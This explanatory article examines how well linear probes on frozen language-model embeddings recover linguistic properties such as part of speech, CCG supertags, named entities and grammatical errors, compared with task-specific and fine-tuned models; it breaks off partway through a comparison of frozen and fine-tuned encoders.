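# Linear Probes on Frozen Contextual Embeddings: Where They Match Task-Specific Models, Where They Fall Short, and Why Conjuncts Are Hard to Recover

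## What a linear probe is and what it is compared with

A linear probe is a small classifier that researchers train on the vectors inside a pretrained language model to find out what those vectors encode about a word, such as its part of speech or the kind of phrase it sits in. The language model does not change during this training. If such a simple classifier predicts the property well, researchers usually conclude that the vectors already encoded it in an accessible form.

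Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the field, traces probing to 2015, when Köhn and, separately, Gupta and colleagues trained classifiers on word vectors to predict grammatical and semantic properties. Liu, Gardner and colleagues (2019), in *Linguistic Knowledge and Transferability of Contextual Representations*, ran linear probes over several language models on a wide set of English tasks. Many of the probes performed nearly as well as systems that other researchers had built for a single task. Some did much worse, with the largest gap in identifying the phrases joined by a word like "and". How to interpret such a gap depends on the information available to the probe and the system it is compared with.

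### Static and contextual embeddings

An embedding is a list of numbers, usually several hundred, that represents a word. Older methods such as GloVe produce static embeddings, in which each word in the vocabulary has the same numbers in every context. For example, "bank" has the same embedding in a sentence about savings and in a sentence about a river.

A contextual embedding is a vector that a pretrained neural network, the encoder, computes for each word in a given sentence. *Masked Language Models*, a textbook chapter by Jurafsky and Martin (2026), explains that a contextual embedding represents a word instance (one occurrence of a word), whereas a static embedding represents a word type (the vocabulary entry). The chapter reprints a plot in which the vectors for "die" from many sentences form separate clusters for the verb, the singular of "dice" and the German article.

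Encoders differ in which words can affect a word's vector. BERT, which Google released in 2018, learns by filling in blanks, so its vector for a word can reflect everything to the left and right of that word. ELMo, from the same year, joins the outputs of two networks, one running through the text forwards and the other backwards. Most large language models that write text are causal, meaning that the vector for a word depends only on that word and the ones before it. In "The bank was steep", a causal model computes its vector for "bank" without "steep", so a probe on that vector cannot use "steep" either, however large the model is.

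An encoder is a stack of layers (twelve in the smaller BERT, with vectors of 768 numbers), and each layer has its own vector for each word. Liu and colleagues train a separate probe on each layer and compare the best one with rival systems. Many encoders also split rarer words into pieces, so researchers must choose which piece represents the word. Liu and colleagues use the last piece, while *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) uses the first. A causal model would compute the first piece's vector before processing the rest of the word.

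### The probe's formula

For a word with embedding h, the probe computes

p = softmax(Wh + b)

If h has d numbers and the task has K labels, W is a grid of weights with K rows and d columns, and b is a list of K numbers. The score for label k is the sum of the numbers in h, weighted by row k of W, plus the k-th number of b. Softmax turns the K scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. The probe predicts the label with the highest probability. Training adjusts W and b so that the correct labels get high probabilities. The encoder stays frozen, so its weights don't change. *Learning Representations through Token Prediction* (2026) still uses this formula, with a penalty on large weights.

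A probe of this kind that maps BERT's 768-dimensional embeddings to 45 part-of-speech tags has 34,605 parameters, compared with roughly 100 million in BERT itself.

In a linear probe, each number in h pushes a label's score up or down at a fixed rate, which cannot depend on any other number. If the vectors marked some property by giving their fifth and ninth numbers the same sign, no choice of W would pick this up, even though the information is there. Liu and colleagues accept this limit on purpose, because they want to know what is *easy* to extract. Belinkov cites another reason from Hupkes and colleagues, who worried that a more complex probe might infer features that the network never uses. Others, including Conneau and colleagues, hold that the vectors may encode some properties non-linearly, and that a linear probe will make these properties wrongly appear to be missing.

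Some tasks concern two words, for instance whether "cat" is the object of "chased". The probe's input is then

[w1, w2, w1 ⊙ w2]

that is, the two embeddings end to end, followed by their elementwise product (first number times first number, second times second, and so on). The product matters. Without it the score would be a sum over one word plus a sum over the other, and replacing the second word would shift the score by the same amount whatever the first word was. Such a probe could learn that verbs tend to have objects and that nouns tend to be objects, but never that this noun goes with this verb. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, use a somewhat richer version for pairs, a bilinear probe, which has a weight for every pairing of a number in one vector with a number in the other.

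### Labels for words, scores for spans

Part-of-speech tagging gives each word one label, so it suits a probe directly. Names and phrases run over several words, and the standard trick is to turn them into word labels too. In the BIO scheme, B marks the beginning of a span, I a word inside it and O a word outside any span. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Sequence Labeling for Parts of Speech and Named Entities*, tag a short sentence this way, with PER for a person, ORG for an organisation and LOC for a place:

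| Word | Label |
|---|---|
| Jane | B-PER |
| Villanueva | I-PER |
| of | O |
| United | B-ORG |
| Airlines | I-ORG |
| Holding | I-ORG |
| discussed | O |
| the | O |
| Chicago | B-LOC |
| route | O |

A simpler variant, IO, drops the B and so cannot separate two spans of the same type that stand side by side.

A linear probe chooses each of these labels from one word's vector alone, so it can label "Airlines" as the inside of an organisation even if it labels "United" as not part of one. Purpose-built taggers often add a conditional random field, a final layer that scores whole sequences of labels and can rule out such combinations.

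The usual score for spans is F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision (P) is the share of marked spans that are correct, and recall (R) is the share of true spans that the system found. F1 is 2PR/(P + R), here multiplied by 100. Suppose a system finds "Jane Villanueva", marks "United Airlines" without "Holding", and misses "Chicago". It marked two spans and got one right, so precision is 1/2. It found one of the three true spans, so recall is 1/3 and F1 is 40. Eight of the ten word labels are still correct. Because a span with one wrong boundary counts as a complete miss, a system can have a low F1 even when it labels most words correctly.

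Part-of-speech accuracy, by contrast, makes differences between systems look smaller than they are. According to Jurafsky and Martin, giving each English word its most frequent tag already yields about 92% accuracy, and people reach about 97%, so a few points are most of the possible improvement.

### Two kinds of tree

Several of the tasks ask about sentence structure, which linguists draw in two ways. Take "The dog chased a cat". A phrase-structure tree groups words into constituents, units that nest inside each other:

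(S (NP The dog) (VP chased (NP a cat)))

S stands for sentence, NP for noun phrase and VP for verb phrase. From the bottom up, the labels above "cat" are NP, VP and S. A probe's task can therefore be to predict the label one, two or three levels above a word, which turns part of the tree into word labels.

A dependency tree links each word to its head, the word it depends on, without grouping words into phrases. In "The dog chased a cat", "chased" is the root. "Dog" depends on it as subject and "cat" as object, while "The" depends on "dog" and "a" on "cat". The whole tree consists of one head per word and a name for each link.

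Most of the English data comes from the Penn Treebank, a collection of text with hand-corrected grammatical annotation that Marcus, Santorini and Marcinkiewicz described in 1993. Its *Wall Street Journal* part has about 50,000 sentences with trees, usually divided into 40,000 for training, 1,700 for development and 2,400 for testing, according to lecture slides from Carnegie Mellon University. These are phrase-structure trees, which researchers who want dependencies convert by rule. Hewitt and Liang convert them to Stanford Dependencies, while Liu and colleagues use its successor, Universal Dependencies. Two dependency scores "on the Penn Treebank" may therefore be based on somewhat different links between words.

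### From the linear probe to the task-specific model

A probe's score means little without a comparison. Belinkov illustrates this by asking whether a score of 87.8 would be high or low. Liu and colleagues train the same linear probe on GloVe's static vectors as a baseline, and the amount by which contextual embeddings beat it is the gain from context. The linear probe is also compared with four stronger kinds of system.

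| System | What training on the task changes | What a word's label can draw on |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | W and b | That word's frozen vector (two vectors in pair tasks) |
| MLP probe | Two grids of weights and their constants | The same frozen vector |
| Task-trained context layer | The layer and the classifier above it | Frozen vectors of other words too |
| Fine-tuned encoder | The encoder and the classifier | One vector, which the encoder now computes to suit the task |
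| Task-specific model | Usually everything | The whole sentence, often with the neighbouring labels |

A multilayer perceptron (MLP) probe puts one hidden layer between the embedding and the scores, computing softmax(W2 g(W1h + b1) + b2), where g typically replaces negative numbers with zero. Because of g, the effect of one number in h can depend on another, so the probe can learn the same-sign pattern above. Liu and colleagues use 1,024 hidden units, while *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* uses 50 as a compromise between simplicity and power. A large MLP may also learn the task itself instead of reading it off the embedding, a concern that motivated Hewitt and Liang's control tasks.

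A task-trained context layer processes a sentence's frozen vectors in order and combines them before predicting labels. Liu and colleagues use an LSTM, a recurrent network that updates a running summary of the sentence at each word. It has 200 units and runs left to right, so a word's label can depend on that word and on earlier ones. The LSTM has slightly fewer weights than their MLP, so any advantage it shows is unlikely to come from size. They also train a much larger model on the same frozen vectors, with two LSTM layers that run in both directions followed by an MLP, to estimate the best performance possible with this set-up. It has no conditional random field because the smaller probes have none.

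Fine-tuning changes the encoder's own weights, usually starting from the pretrained values and with a plain classifier on top. The classifier may be as simple as the linear probe's and may still take in one vector per word, but the vectors change as the encoder is trained. Jurafsky and Martin's textbook uses the term more loosely, to include cases where the encoder stays frozen and only the new classifier is trained. Liu and colleagues distinguish the two, and treat fine-tuning and a context layer over fixed vectors as alternative ways to supply context that the task requires.

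Task-specific models are those designed for one job, such as a named-entity tagger or a parser. Liu and colleagues compared the probe with the best published result for each task, excluding any system that used pretrained contextual embeddings. The comparison is therefore between a trivial classifier that benefits from a language model's pretraining and an elaborate model that does not. When the probe wins, it is largely because of pretraining, and a task-specific model that also used the embeddings might well have done better than both.

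### Three explanations for a failure

Liu and colleagues give two reasons why a probe might do badly. The embedding may lack both the information and anything that correlates with it well enough to serve instead, or the information may be there but the probe too weak to extract it.

The MLP and LSTM are nearly equal in size, so comparing them helps show whether the linear probe was too weak or the word's vector lacks the needed information. If the probe was merely too weak, both larger readouts should help by about the same amount. If the information is missing from the vector, the MLP should help little, but the LSTM can still succeed because it can compute what is missing from other words' vectors.

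But a model with access to other words' vectors might also succeed because the information is already in the frozen embeddings, spread over several of them. Liu and colleagues do not list this possibility. Take the label three levels above "cat" in the example sentence. The vector for "cat" might record that the word is the object of a verb, and the vector for "chased" that this verb is the main verb of the sentence. Together, these two facts determine the label (a noun phrase, in a verb phrase, directly under S), but neither does so alone. An LSTM that got this label right might have inferred the structure itself or only combined the two facts, and its score would be the same either way.

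In the information-theoretic terms Belinkov uses to describe probing, the label would share little information with the word's own vector and a lot with the vectors of the whole sentence. But Hewitt and Liang note that if an encoding loses nothing, a sufficiently expressive probe with enough data can learn any task on top of it. The vectors of a whole sentence nearly meet that condition, because the words can usually be recovered from them, and a good parser needs only the words. So a sentence's vectors almost always "contain" its structure, which is not very interesting. The spread-out explanation is informative only if a light readout over a few vectors is enough, without parsing the sentence again.

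Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020) found that a token's embedding carries a significant amount of information about exactly which words stand next to it. *Spying on your neighbors* (2020) also examines this subject by probing. A word's own vector may therefore contain some of what a probe needs from the neighbours, but as information about which words they are, not how they fit together. An MLP with enough training data could conceivably use this information. A linear probe is much less likely to, so in such a case there is little difference between information that is missing and information that is too hard to extract.

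## The 2019 comparison across sixteen tasks, and where the linear probe kept up

Liu and colleagues tested six encoders. Three are versions of ELMo: the original with two LSTM layers, one with four, and one with six transformer layers in place of LSTMs. A transformer layer computes a word's new vector directly from the vectors of the words it can draw on, rather than from a running summary as an LSTM does. The other three are the OpenAI transformer (a 12-layer causal model from 2018) and two sizes of BERT, with 12 and 24 layers.

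Training ran for at most 50 epochs (passes through the training data) and stopped sooner if three epochs passed without improvement. Besides the probes on single layers, Liu and colleagues trained one on a "scalar mix", a weighted average of all the layers, with the averaging weights learned along with the probe's own.

The preprint's abstract counts seventeen tasks and the published one sixteen. The detailed results have 21 columns, because some tasks use two corpora or come in several variants. There are three kinds of task:

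- labels for single words: part of speech, supertags, semantic tags, the constituents above a word, the meaning of prepositions, and whether an event happened
- spans of words: short phrases, names, errors in learners' English, and conjuncts
- pairs of words: whether one depends on the other, what kind of dependency it is, and whether both refer to the same thing

Ten of the columns include a score for the best earlier system. The table shows eight of these scores next to those of the linear probe on BERT-large's best layer.

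| Task | GloVe probe | BERT-large probe | Best earlier system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, Penn Treebank | 90.49 | 96.73 | 97.96 |
| Part of speech, English Web Treebank | 83.93 | 95.80 | 95.82 |
| CCG supertags | 71.58 | 94.28 | 94.7 |
| Semantic tags | 80.92 | 93.83 | 95.15 |
| Short phrases (F1) | 62.28 | 93.64 | 95.77 |
| Event factuality (correlation × 100) | 49.70 | 76.25 | 77.10 |
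| Preposition role | 40.79 | 79.17 | 66.89 |
| Preposition function | 51.54 | 90.13 | 78.29 |

The probe easily beat the earlier system on prepositions. It trailed by less than 1.5 points on five other tasks in the table and by about two on short phrases. On the two tasks left out of the table, it beat the earlier system at detecting learners' errors and trailed by about seven F1 points on names. Conjuncts have no earlier score for comparison, but the probe's F1 did not exceed 48 with any single layer of any encoder.

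The preprint gives two different "earlier best" figures for two of the tasks. For error detection they are 39.83 and 34.76, both well below the probe's 46.46. For part of speech on the English Web Treebank they are 95.82 and 96.73. The probe ties the first and trails the second by almost a point. The second figure is also BERT-large's score on the Penn Treebank, so it may be a copying error. The table uses 95.82, which the preprint credits to a specific 2018 system.

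### Supertags

The most impressive near-tie is probably on supertags, which are much more detailed than parts of speech. They come from Combinatory Categorial Grammar (CCG), a theory of grammar in which a word's label specifies what the word combines with. A word or phrase labeled `X/Y` combines with a Y on its right to form an X, and one labeled `X\Y` combines with a Y on its left to form an X. *Exploring the Syntactic Abilities of RNNs with Multi-task Learning* (2017) gives the example of "smile", labeled `S\NP` because it forms a sentence (S) with a noun phrase (NP) on its left, and "build", labeled `(S\NP)/NP`. In "They build houses", "build" first combines with "houses" to form `S\NP`, which then combines with "They" to form S.

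In *Something Old, Something New*, Clark (2021) uses a Wikipedia sentence to show why CCG supertags are hard to predict. The sentence describes a symbol that "is thought to have been inspired by a carving in the cornice" of a house. In the Penn Treebank, "by" and "in" have the same part-of-speech tag. In CCG, "by" is `((S\NP)\(S\NP))/NP`, because its phrase modifies the verb phrase to its left, while "in" is `(NP\NP)/NP`, because its phrase modifies the noun phrase "a carving". To label "in" correctly, a tagger must work out that "in the cornice" describes where the carving is, not where the inspiring happened. This is a classic difficulty in parsing, which is why supertagging is known as "almost parsing". The usual training data contains 1,286 categories, 439 of which occur only once, compared with about 50 part-of-speech tags.

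A linear probe can still predict these labels because each one describes a single word's place in the sentence, and the encoder has already put much of that information into the word's vector. The GloVe probe's 71.58% is almost identical to the 71.6% that *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (2018) reports for a baseline that gives each word its most frequent supertag. Probes on BERT-large's vectors score about the same at layer 0 (71.06%), before other words have influenced the vectors, but pass 88% at layer 4 and peak at 94.28% at layer 16.

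The OpenAI transformer did far worse, reaching 82.69% at its best layer. It is a causal model, so it cannot see later words, and a word's category often depends on them. After "She ate", a following noun phrase makes "ate" `(S\NP)/NP`, and a full stop makes it `S\NP`. *Syntactic Surprisal From Neural Models Predicts, But Underestimates, Human Processing Difficulty* (2022) supports this explanation. Its left-to-right LSTMs learned supertagging directly, alongside predicting the next word, and still ranked the correct tag first only 84.1% to 84.5% of the time. Bidirectional LSTMs can reach 94.1%. The OpenAI model's shortfall is therefore probably mostly due to missing information, which a larger probe on the same vectors would not recover.

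### Prepositions and factuality

The preposition task, from Schneider and colleagues' 2018 work, assigns two labels to each preposition. The role is the relation in the situation described, and the function is the meaning the preposition itself contributes. In "she works at a bank", the role is the relation between an organisation and its member, but the function of "at" is location. Liu and colleagues used only single-word prepositions and rescored Schneider's system on that subset, so its figures here differ from the published ones.

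The probe's lead of about 12 points on both labels is the largest in the comparison. All the scores for this task are consistent with a test set of 456 prepositions, so 79.17% means 361 correct roles, against the earlier system's 305. That lead is far too large to be chance, but small differences on this task mean little. For example, BERT-base's best layer scored 79.61%, which is only two more correct roles than BERT-large's best layer. Choosing the best layer also slightly inflates the probe's scores. BERT-large's 90.13% for function comes from layer 16, and the next layer scored 87.06%, or 14 fewer correct.

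One plausible reason for the probe's large lead here is the small amount of labelled data. A model without pretraining has to learn what the surrounding words mean from the same few examples that teach it the labels, while the probe's input vectors already contain much of this information. Supertagging has almost 40,000 training sentences, so a purpose-built model needs pretraining less.

The event factuality task is to judge whether an event happened according to the text, on a scale from −3 (certainly not) to 3 (certainly). The score is the correlation with people's judgements. A GloVe probe must predict the same number for "lock" in "She remembered to lock the door" and "She forgot to lock the door", because a static embedding is the same in both, even though the event happened only in the first. With contextual embeddings the correlation rises from 0.50 to 0.76, just below the 0.77 of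 a system that Rudinger and colleagues had built for the task. Even the causal OpenAI transformer reached 0.74, probably because the words that determine factuality, such as "forgot" or "didn't", usually come before the verb.

### How competitive is "competitive"?

Liu and colleagues call the probes competitive with the best task-specific models. This is fair for most rows of the table when comparing accuracy, but more generous when comparing errors. On the Penn Treebank, the probe mislabels the part of speech of 3.27% of words and the earlier system 2.04%, so the probe makes 60% more errors. On supertags it makes only 8% more, or roughly 1.3 errors per sentence against 1.2, with about 23 words per sentence.

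The result also depends on which earlier systems the probe was compared with. Those systems lacked pretrained contextual embeddings, but some had other advantages. According to Clark's history of CCG supertagging, the bidirectional LSTM of Lewis and colleagues (the source of the 94.7% figure) scored 94.1% on development data, and 94.9% after its developers added training sentences that two different parsers had labelled the same way. The 94.7% probably comes from the version trained with the extra sentences.

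The frozen probe is noticeably less accurate than the same encoder after fine-tuning. *Supertagging Combinatory Categorial Grammar with Attentive Graph Convolutional Networks* (2020) reports 96.04% on development data for a supertagger based on BERT-large, and *Revisiting Supertagging for Faster HPSG Parsing* (2023) lists 96.25% on the standard test section for a 2020 system. The probe reaches 94.28%, so it would have to remove about a third of its errors to match them. Its vectors still contain most of the information a supertagger needs.

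To test how much of the probe's success is due to pretraining, and to what kind, Liu and colleagues trained ELMo's original architecture from scratch on the Penn Treebank, once to predict neighbouring words and once on each of eleven labelled tasks. They then ran linear probes on the frozen representations and averaged the scores over the target tasks. The figures below are for the scalar mix of layers, except for GloVe, which has only one layer.

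| Pretraining | Average probe score |
|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 54.42 |
| Conjunct identification | 56.92 |
| GloVe, static vectors | 60.55 |
| Short phrases | 63.96 |
| Supertags | 66.06 |
| Naming dependency links | 66.07 |
| Predicting neighbouring words | 66.49 |
| Predicting neighbouring words, on a billion words | 78.90 |

With the data held fixed, pretraining on word prediction was slightly better on average than the alternatives. A labelled task did better when it resembled the target. For example, naming dependency links in the Penn Treebank was the best preparation for naming them in web text. Pretraining on more text made a much larger difference, about 12 points. The probe has this advantage over the earlier systems, and a labelled corpus can't supply it. But quantity alone doesn't explain the result, since the GloVe vectors come from 840 billion words and score 18 points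 lower than ELMo, which was trained on one billion.

Scores on the word-pair tasks are not comparable to parsing scores. BERT-large's best layer reached 89.62% at deciding whether one word depends on another in the Penn Treebank. But Liu and colleagues gave the probe one randomly chosen wrong pair for each true one, so guessing yields 50%, and the GloVe probe reaches 74.14%. A parser has to find a word's head among all the other words in the sentence. In a 23-word sentence, a probe that wrongly accepted a tenth of random pairs would accept about two false heads for every word. A parser would keep only the highest-scoring candidate, so neither figure can be converted into the other, but 90% on this test is a much weaker result than 90% of heads correct. The probe that names the type of link reached 96.18%, but its task is easier still because it receives only pairs that are linked.

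### Which layers work best

In the two LSTM versions of ELMo, the first layer above the context-independent vectors is the best for most tasks, and scores fall from there. The four-layer version scores 93.81% on supertags at layer 1, then 92.47%, 91.56% and 90.67% at layers 2 to 4. In transformers the best layer varies by task and is usually near the middle. BERT-large drops from 94.28% on supertags at layer 16 to 87.65% at layer 24, which is lower than at layer 4. If Liu and colleagues had probed only the final layer, BERT-large would have scored seven points below the earlier system instead of nearly matching it.

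They attribute this to an encoder's upper layers specialising in the pretraining task. To test the explanation, they retrained the word-prediction step on each layer of the ELMo models and measured perplexity, which is lower when the predictions are better. In the LSTMs, higher layers had lower perplexity and worse probe scores. They argue that because each vector has a fixed size, a layer that gets better at predicting neighbouring words loses information that is useful for other tasks. Transformers showed no such steady trend, although the top layer was again best at predicting words.

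In BERT-large, the best layer also depends on the kind of task. It is 13 or 14 for part of speech in the Penn Treebank, 16 for supertags, 19 for factuality and 21 for deciding whether two words refer to the same thing. Liu and colleagues suggest that some aspects of meaning show up in higher layers because they happen to be useful for predicting words, not because the network handles grammar first and meaning later. Neighbouring layers also often differ little. Part-of-speech accuracy, for instance, changes by only 0.06 points from layer 13 to layer 16.

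A scalar mix avoids having to choose a layer. For transformers, it beat the best single layer on most tasks (94.48% on supertags for BERT-large), while for the LSTM models the first layer alone was usually better.

### What is linearly readable in newer models

No 2025 or 2026 study considered here repeats the whole 2019 comparison, but several examine parts of it in newer models. The broadest, *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025), covers 25 models from BERT to Llama 3.1 8B in six languages. It tested whether probes could identify a word's dictionary form ("walk" for "walked") and its inflection (past tense for "walked"). It compared a linear regression probe with a penalty on large weights to an MLP probe with 64 hidden units. When a word was split into pieces, the probes used the last piece, as in Liu and colleagues' study.

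Inflection was easy to predict in every model and at almost every depth. The table gives the linear probe's English accuracy in per cent at the start, middle and end of three models.

| Model | Inflection: start / middle / end | Dictionary word: start / middle / end |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 93.8 / 97.8 / 94.9 | 89.6 / 73.7 / 53.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 91.2 / 97.4 / 96.2 | 86.4 / 79.6 / 74.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 91.5 / 96.6 / 95.8 | 91.6 / 76.9 / 78.1 |

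Llama and Qwen are causal, yet they match BERT on inflection, which the OpenAI transformer did not do on supertags. Inflection depends much less than supertags on what follows a word. Li and Subramani mention earlier work by Acs and colleagues, who found preceding context more informative than following context for such features. Much of a word's inflection is also visible in the word itself, which would explain why accuracy is above 90% before the first layer.

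High accuracy at the start of a model can be misleading, however. Li and Subramani also trained probes on labels assigned at random to each word form, and subtracted their accuracy from that of probes trained on the real labels to get what they call selectivity. For inflection in Llama 3 8B, selectivity is about 0.5 from a quarter of the way up the model but only 0.04 at the start, where the probe learns random labels almost as well as real ones. For dictionary words, selectivity stays close to zero in most models, so the high early scores mostly reflect memorised word forms. The decline with depth is therefore weak evidence that models discard word identity. The evidence is weaker still because, as Li and Subramani note, there are far more dictionary words than inflections to choose between, and the probe's errors are concentrated on rare words.

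Parts of speech can also be read from the embeddings, though studies differ on how this changes with depth. *Every Part Has Its Role* (2026) trained linear probes at nine layers to distinguish nouns, verbs and adjectives, and found that accuracy rises in later layers and with further post-training (training after the initial pretraining). *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (2026) used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a vector as a combination of a few features from a large inventory. The paper's overall measure of part-of-speech information rose by only 19% from layer 2 to layer 30, although the features involved changed. The two results are compatible, since categories can become easier for a linear probe to separate without taking up much more of the representation.

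Probes can also read some properties of whole sentences. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) trained probes on pairs of acceptable and unacceptable sentences from BLiMP, a test of English grammar, and applied them to a different, synthetic set. The area under the curve, which is the chance that a grammatical sentence scores above an ungrammatical one, was 0.97 for Llama 3.2 1B and 0.98 for Llama 3.1 8B. Since the test sentences came from another source, the probes can't have succeeded just by memorising BLiMP's vocabulary.

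It is less clear whether the model uses the properties a probe can read. *Every Part Has Its Role* found that extra post-training on verbs brought the most consistent gains on later tasks, without a correspondingly large rise in how well probes could predict parts of speech. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) found no convincing evidence that how well probes recover dependency trees from a language model predicts how well that model chooses the grammatical sentence in BLiMP's pairs. A high probe score therefore shows that information is available in the vectors, which is enough for building a tagger on them, but it is little evidence of how good the model's own grammar is.

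## Named entities and grammatical errors: gaps that mostly close

Using ELMo's vectors, the linear probe of Liu and colleagues scored 8.5 F1 points below the best earlier system at finding names in news text, and 10.5 points below at finding errors in learners' English. A larger probe shrinks or closes both gaps, and a better encoder alone does the same for errors. The gap on names is more persistent, with small probes on frozen models still scoring well below fine-tuned models in 2025 and 2026.

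### The two tasks and their scores

Named entity recognition means finding the names in a text and deciding what kind of thing each one refers to. The standard English dataset, from the CoNLL 2003 shared task, is newswire text with names labelled as person, location, organisation or miscellaneous. It has 14,041 sentences for training, 3,250 for development and 3,453 for testing.

Grammatical error detection means marking the words that need editing to make a sentence grammatical. The data comes from the First Certificate in English corpus, a set of short essays by language learners in which professional examiners marked the mistakes. In *Compositional Sequence Labeling Models for Error Detection in Learner Writing*, Rei and Yannakoudakis (2016) turned these marks into one label per word, labelling every word inside a marked error as incorrect. According to *Auxiliary Objectives for Neural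 Error Detection Models* (2017), the label for a missing word goes on the next word, and the corpus has 28,731 training, 2,222 development and 2,720 test sentences.

An invented learner's sentence shows both kinds of label:

| Word | Name label | Error label |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | B-PER | correct |
| has | O | correct |
| went | O | incorrect |
| to | O | correct |
| station | O | incorrect |
| in | O | correct |
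| New | B-LOC | correct |
| York | I-LOC | correct |

"Went" should be "gone", and "station" is labeled as an error because "the" is missing before it. Another corrector might change "has went" to "went" and mark "has" instead, so error detection often has more than one reasonable answer.

The score for names is span F1, and a name's type must be right as well as its boundaries. For errors, precision and recall are calculated over single words. Researchers in this field usually combine them into F0.5 instead of F1, because accurate feedback matters more to learners than complete feedback. The general formula is

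F_β = (1 + β²)PR / (β²P + R)

where β is 1 for F1 and 0.5 for F0.5, which favours precision.

Liu and colleagues don't say whether their scores for grammatical errors are F1 or F0.5, but the best earlier result they cite, 39.83, shows that they use F1. It comes from Rei and Søgaard's *Jointly Learning to Label Sentences and Tokens* (2018), and it is the F1 for that system's precision of 65.53 and recall of 28.61. The paper's headline score is an F0.5 of 52.07. The other "earlier best" in the preprint, 34.76, is also an F1, from the same two researchers' *Zero-shot Sequence Labeling* (2018).

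Rei and Søgaard's system marked few words as errors and was usually right about them, which F0.5 rewards. The linear probe on BERT-large beat it on F1, with 46.46. At that F1, the probe would need a precision of about 57 and a recall of about 39 to match the system on F0.5. If its precision and recall were equal, its F0.5 would also be 46.46, more than five points below the system's. Liu and colleagues report only F1, so the probe might not beat the system on F0.5, the field's preferred measure.

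Error detection scores also depend heavily on who corrected the text. Rei and Søgaard tested their system on 1,312 sentences that two annotators had corrected separately. Its F0.5 was 22.14 against one annotator's corrections and 29.65 against the other's.

### Larger readouts on ELMo

Liu and colleagues trained three larger readouts on the original ELMo and took the best layer for each. All scores are F1.

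| Readout on frozen ELMo | Names | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 82.85 | 29.37 |
| MLP probe | 87.19 | 47.45 |
| One-way LSTM, then linear | 88.08 | 48.90 |
| Two-layer two-way LSTM, then MLP | 90.05 | 48.34 |
| Earlier best, no contextual embeddings | 91.38 | 39.83 |

If the information were missing from a word's own vector, the one-way LSTM should do much better than the similarly sized MLP, as it does on conjuncts. Here its lead is 0.9 points on names and 1.5 on errors. Liu and colleagues therefore conclude that the linear probe simply needed more capacity to extract information that was already in the embedding. (The MLP may instead have learned part of the task itself, which is what control tasks are meant to detect.)

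The argument is stronger for grammatical errors than for named entities. On errors, the two-way LSTM did slightly worse than the small LSTM, so neither extra context nor extra weights helped further. On named entities, the two-way LSTM beat the MLP by almost three points. It is both larger than the other readouts and able to use later words, so we can't tell from this experiment which of these helped.

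One plausible reason a hidden layer helps so much with errors is that many errors are mismatches between words that are each fine alone, as in "has went". Suppose an ELMo vector encodes the verb's form and, separately, the form the context requires. An MLP can detect whether the two match, but a linear probe cannot, just as it cannot learn the same-sign pattern described earlier.

### A success on BERT and a failure on ELMo

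Liu and colleagues list error detection among the tasks where the linear probe beats the best earlier system, and later among its failures, because the result depends on the encoder. The earlier system scores 39.83. The linear probe's best score is higher on BERT-base (43.30) and BERT-large (46.46), but lower on the OpenAI transformer (33.10) and the three versions of ELMo (between 29 and 31).

A better encoder therefore closed the gap with no change to the probe. The linear probe on BERT-large does almost as well as the MLP on ELMo (47.45), which suggests that BERT's vectors encode errors in a form that a weighted sum can detect. This form develops mostly in the middle of the network, where the probe's score rises from 34.49 at layer 11 to 44.92 at layer 15.

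The reason BERT is better at this is less certain. BERT's layers combine the words on both sides of a position, whereas ELMo's forward and backward networks never interact, so BERT has more opportunity to compute whether a word fits its surroundings. But BERT's training text was also about four times as large, and Liu and colleagues did not control for such differences.

### Why names stay short

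BERT helps much less with named entity recognition. The linear probe on BERT-large scores 84.44, 1.6 points above ELMo and seven below the earlier system.

The OpenAI transformer has the lowest named-entity score of the six encoders, 58.14, not far above GloVe's 53.22. This is probably because it is the only one trained on lowercased text, which removes an obvious clue to English names. It is also the only causal encoder, but layer 0 helps separate the two causes, because the vectors there don't yet depend on other words and reading direction cannot matter. On supertags, its layer 0 and GloVe both score 71.58. On names, its layer 0 scores 46.29, seven points below GloVe, whose vectors distinguish upper and lower case. ELMo's layer 0, which is built from the letters of each word, scores 64.39.

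For the other encoders, a larger problem is that the probe picks each label separately, with no conditional random field (CRF) on top. In *To Tune or Not to Tune?*, Peters, Ruder and Smith (2019) got an F1 of 91.9 on the CoNLL 2003 development set with a CRF directly on top of frozen ELMo vectors, and 95.5 when they added a bidirectional LSTM between the vectors and the CRF.

The linear probe's 82.85 is a test score, so it is not directly comparable to these figures. The version with the LSTM fell from 95.5 on the development set to 91.7 on the test set. If the version without it fell by the same amount, it would score about 88 on the test set, five points more than the linear probe. This rough estimate combines results from two papers, but it suggests that choosing labels jointly accounts for more than half of the 8.5-point gap.

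Liu and colleagues give a different explanation, that pretrained encoders capture little transferable information about entities. Later evidence makes this doubtful, at least for finding where names begin and end. Morand, Tomeh and colleagues (2025), in *ToMMeR*, trained a probe with fewer than 300,000 weights to find mentions of entities using the vectors of a frozen language model. The probe scores how well each pair of words matches by the cosine similarity of two learned projections of their vectors, then combines these scores with separate scores for the last word of the span and the word after it. With Llama 3.2 1B as the encoder, it found 94.8% of the names in CoNLL 2003 without any training on that data. Its performance was already near its best with vectors from the first layer.

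The probe's precision on CoNLL 2003 was only 33.6%, because it also marked many phrases that the dataset doesn't count as names. On two other datasets, Morand and colleagues had a language model judge such extra phrases, checked its judgments against human annotators, and estimated that about 90% of what the probe marked was a genuine mention. Recall on another dataset, ACE 2005, was 42%, partly because its annotators included "the" in "the president" and also marked pronouns. So a probe must also learn each dataset's convention for what to mark, and there is no reason to expect language-model pretraining to teach it.

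### Freezing against fine-tuning

Peters and colleagues also compared frozen encoders with fine-tuned ones on seven tasks. For names, the frozen systems had the two-way LSTM and CRF on top. The fine-tuned ELMo had only a CRF, and the fine-tuned BERT only a softmax layer. The test scores were nearly identical:

| Encoder | Frozen, with LSTM and CRF | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| ELMo | 91.7 | 91.9 |
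| BERT-base | 92.2 | 92.4 |

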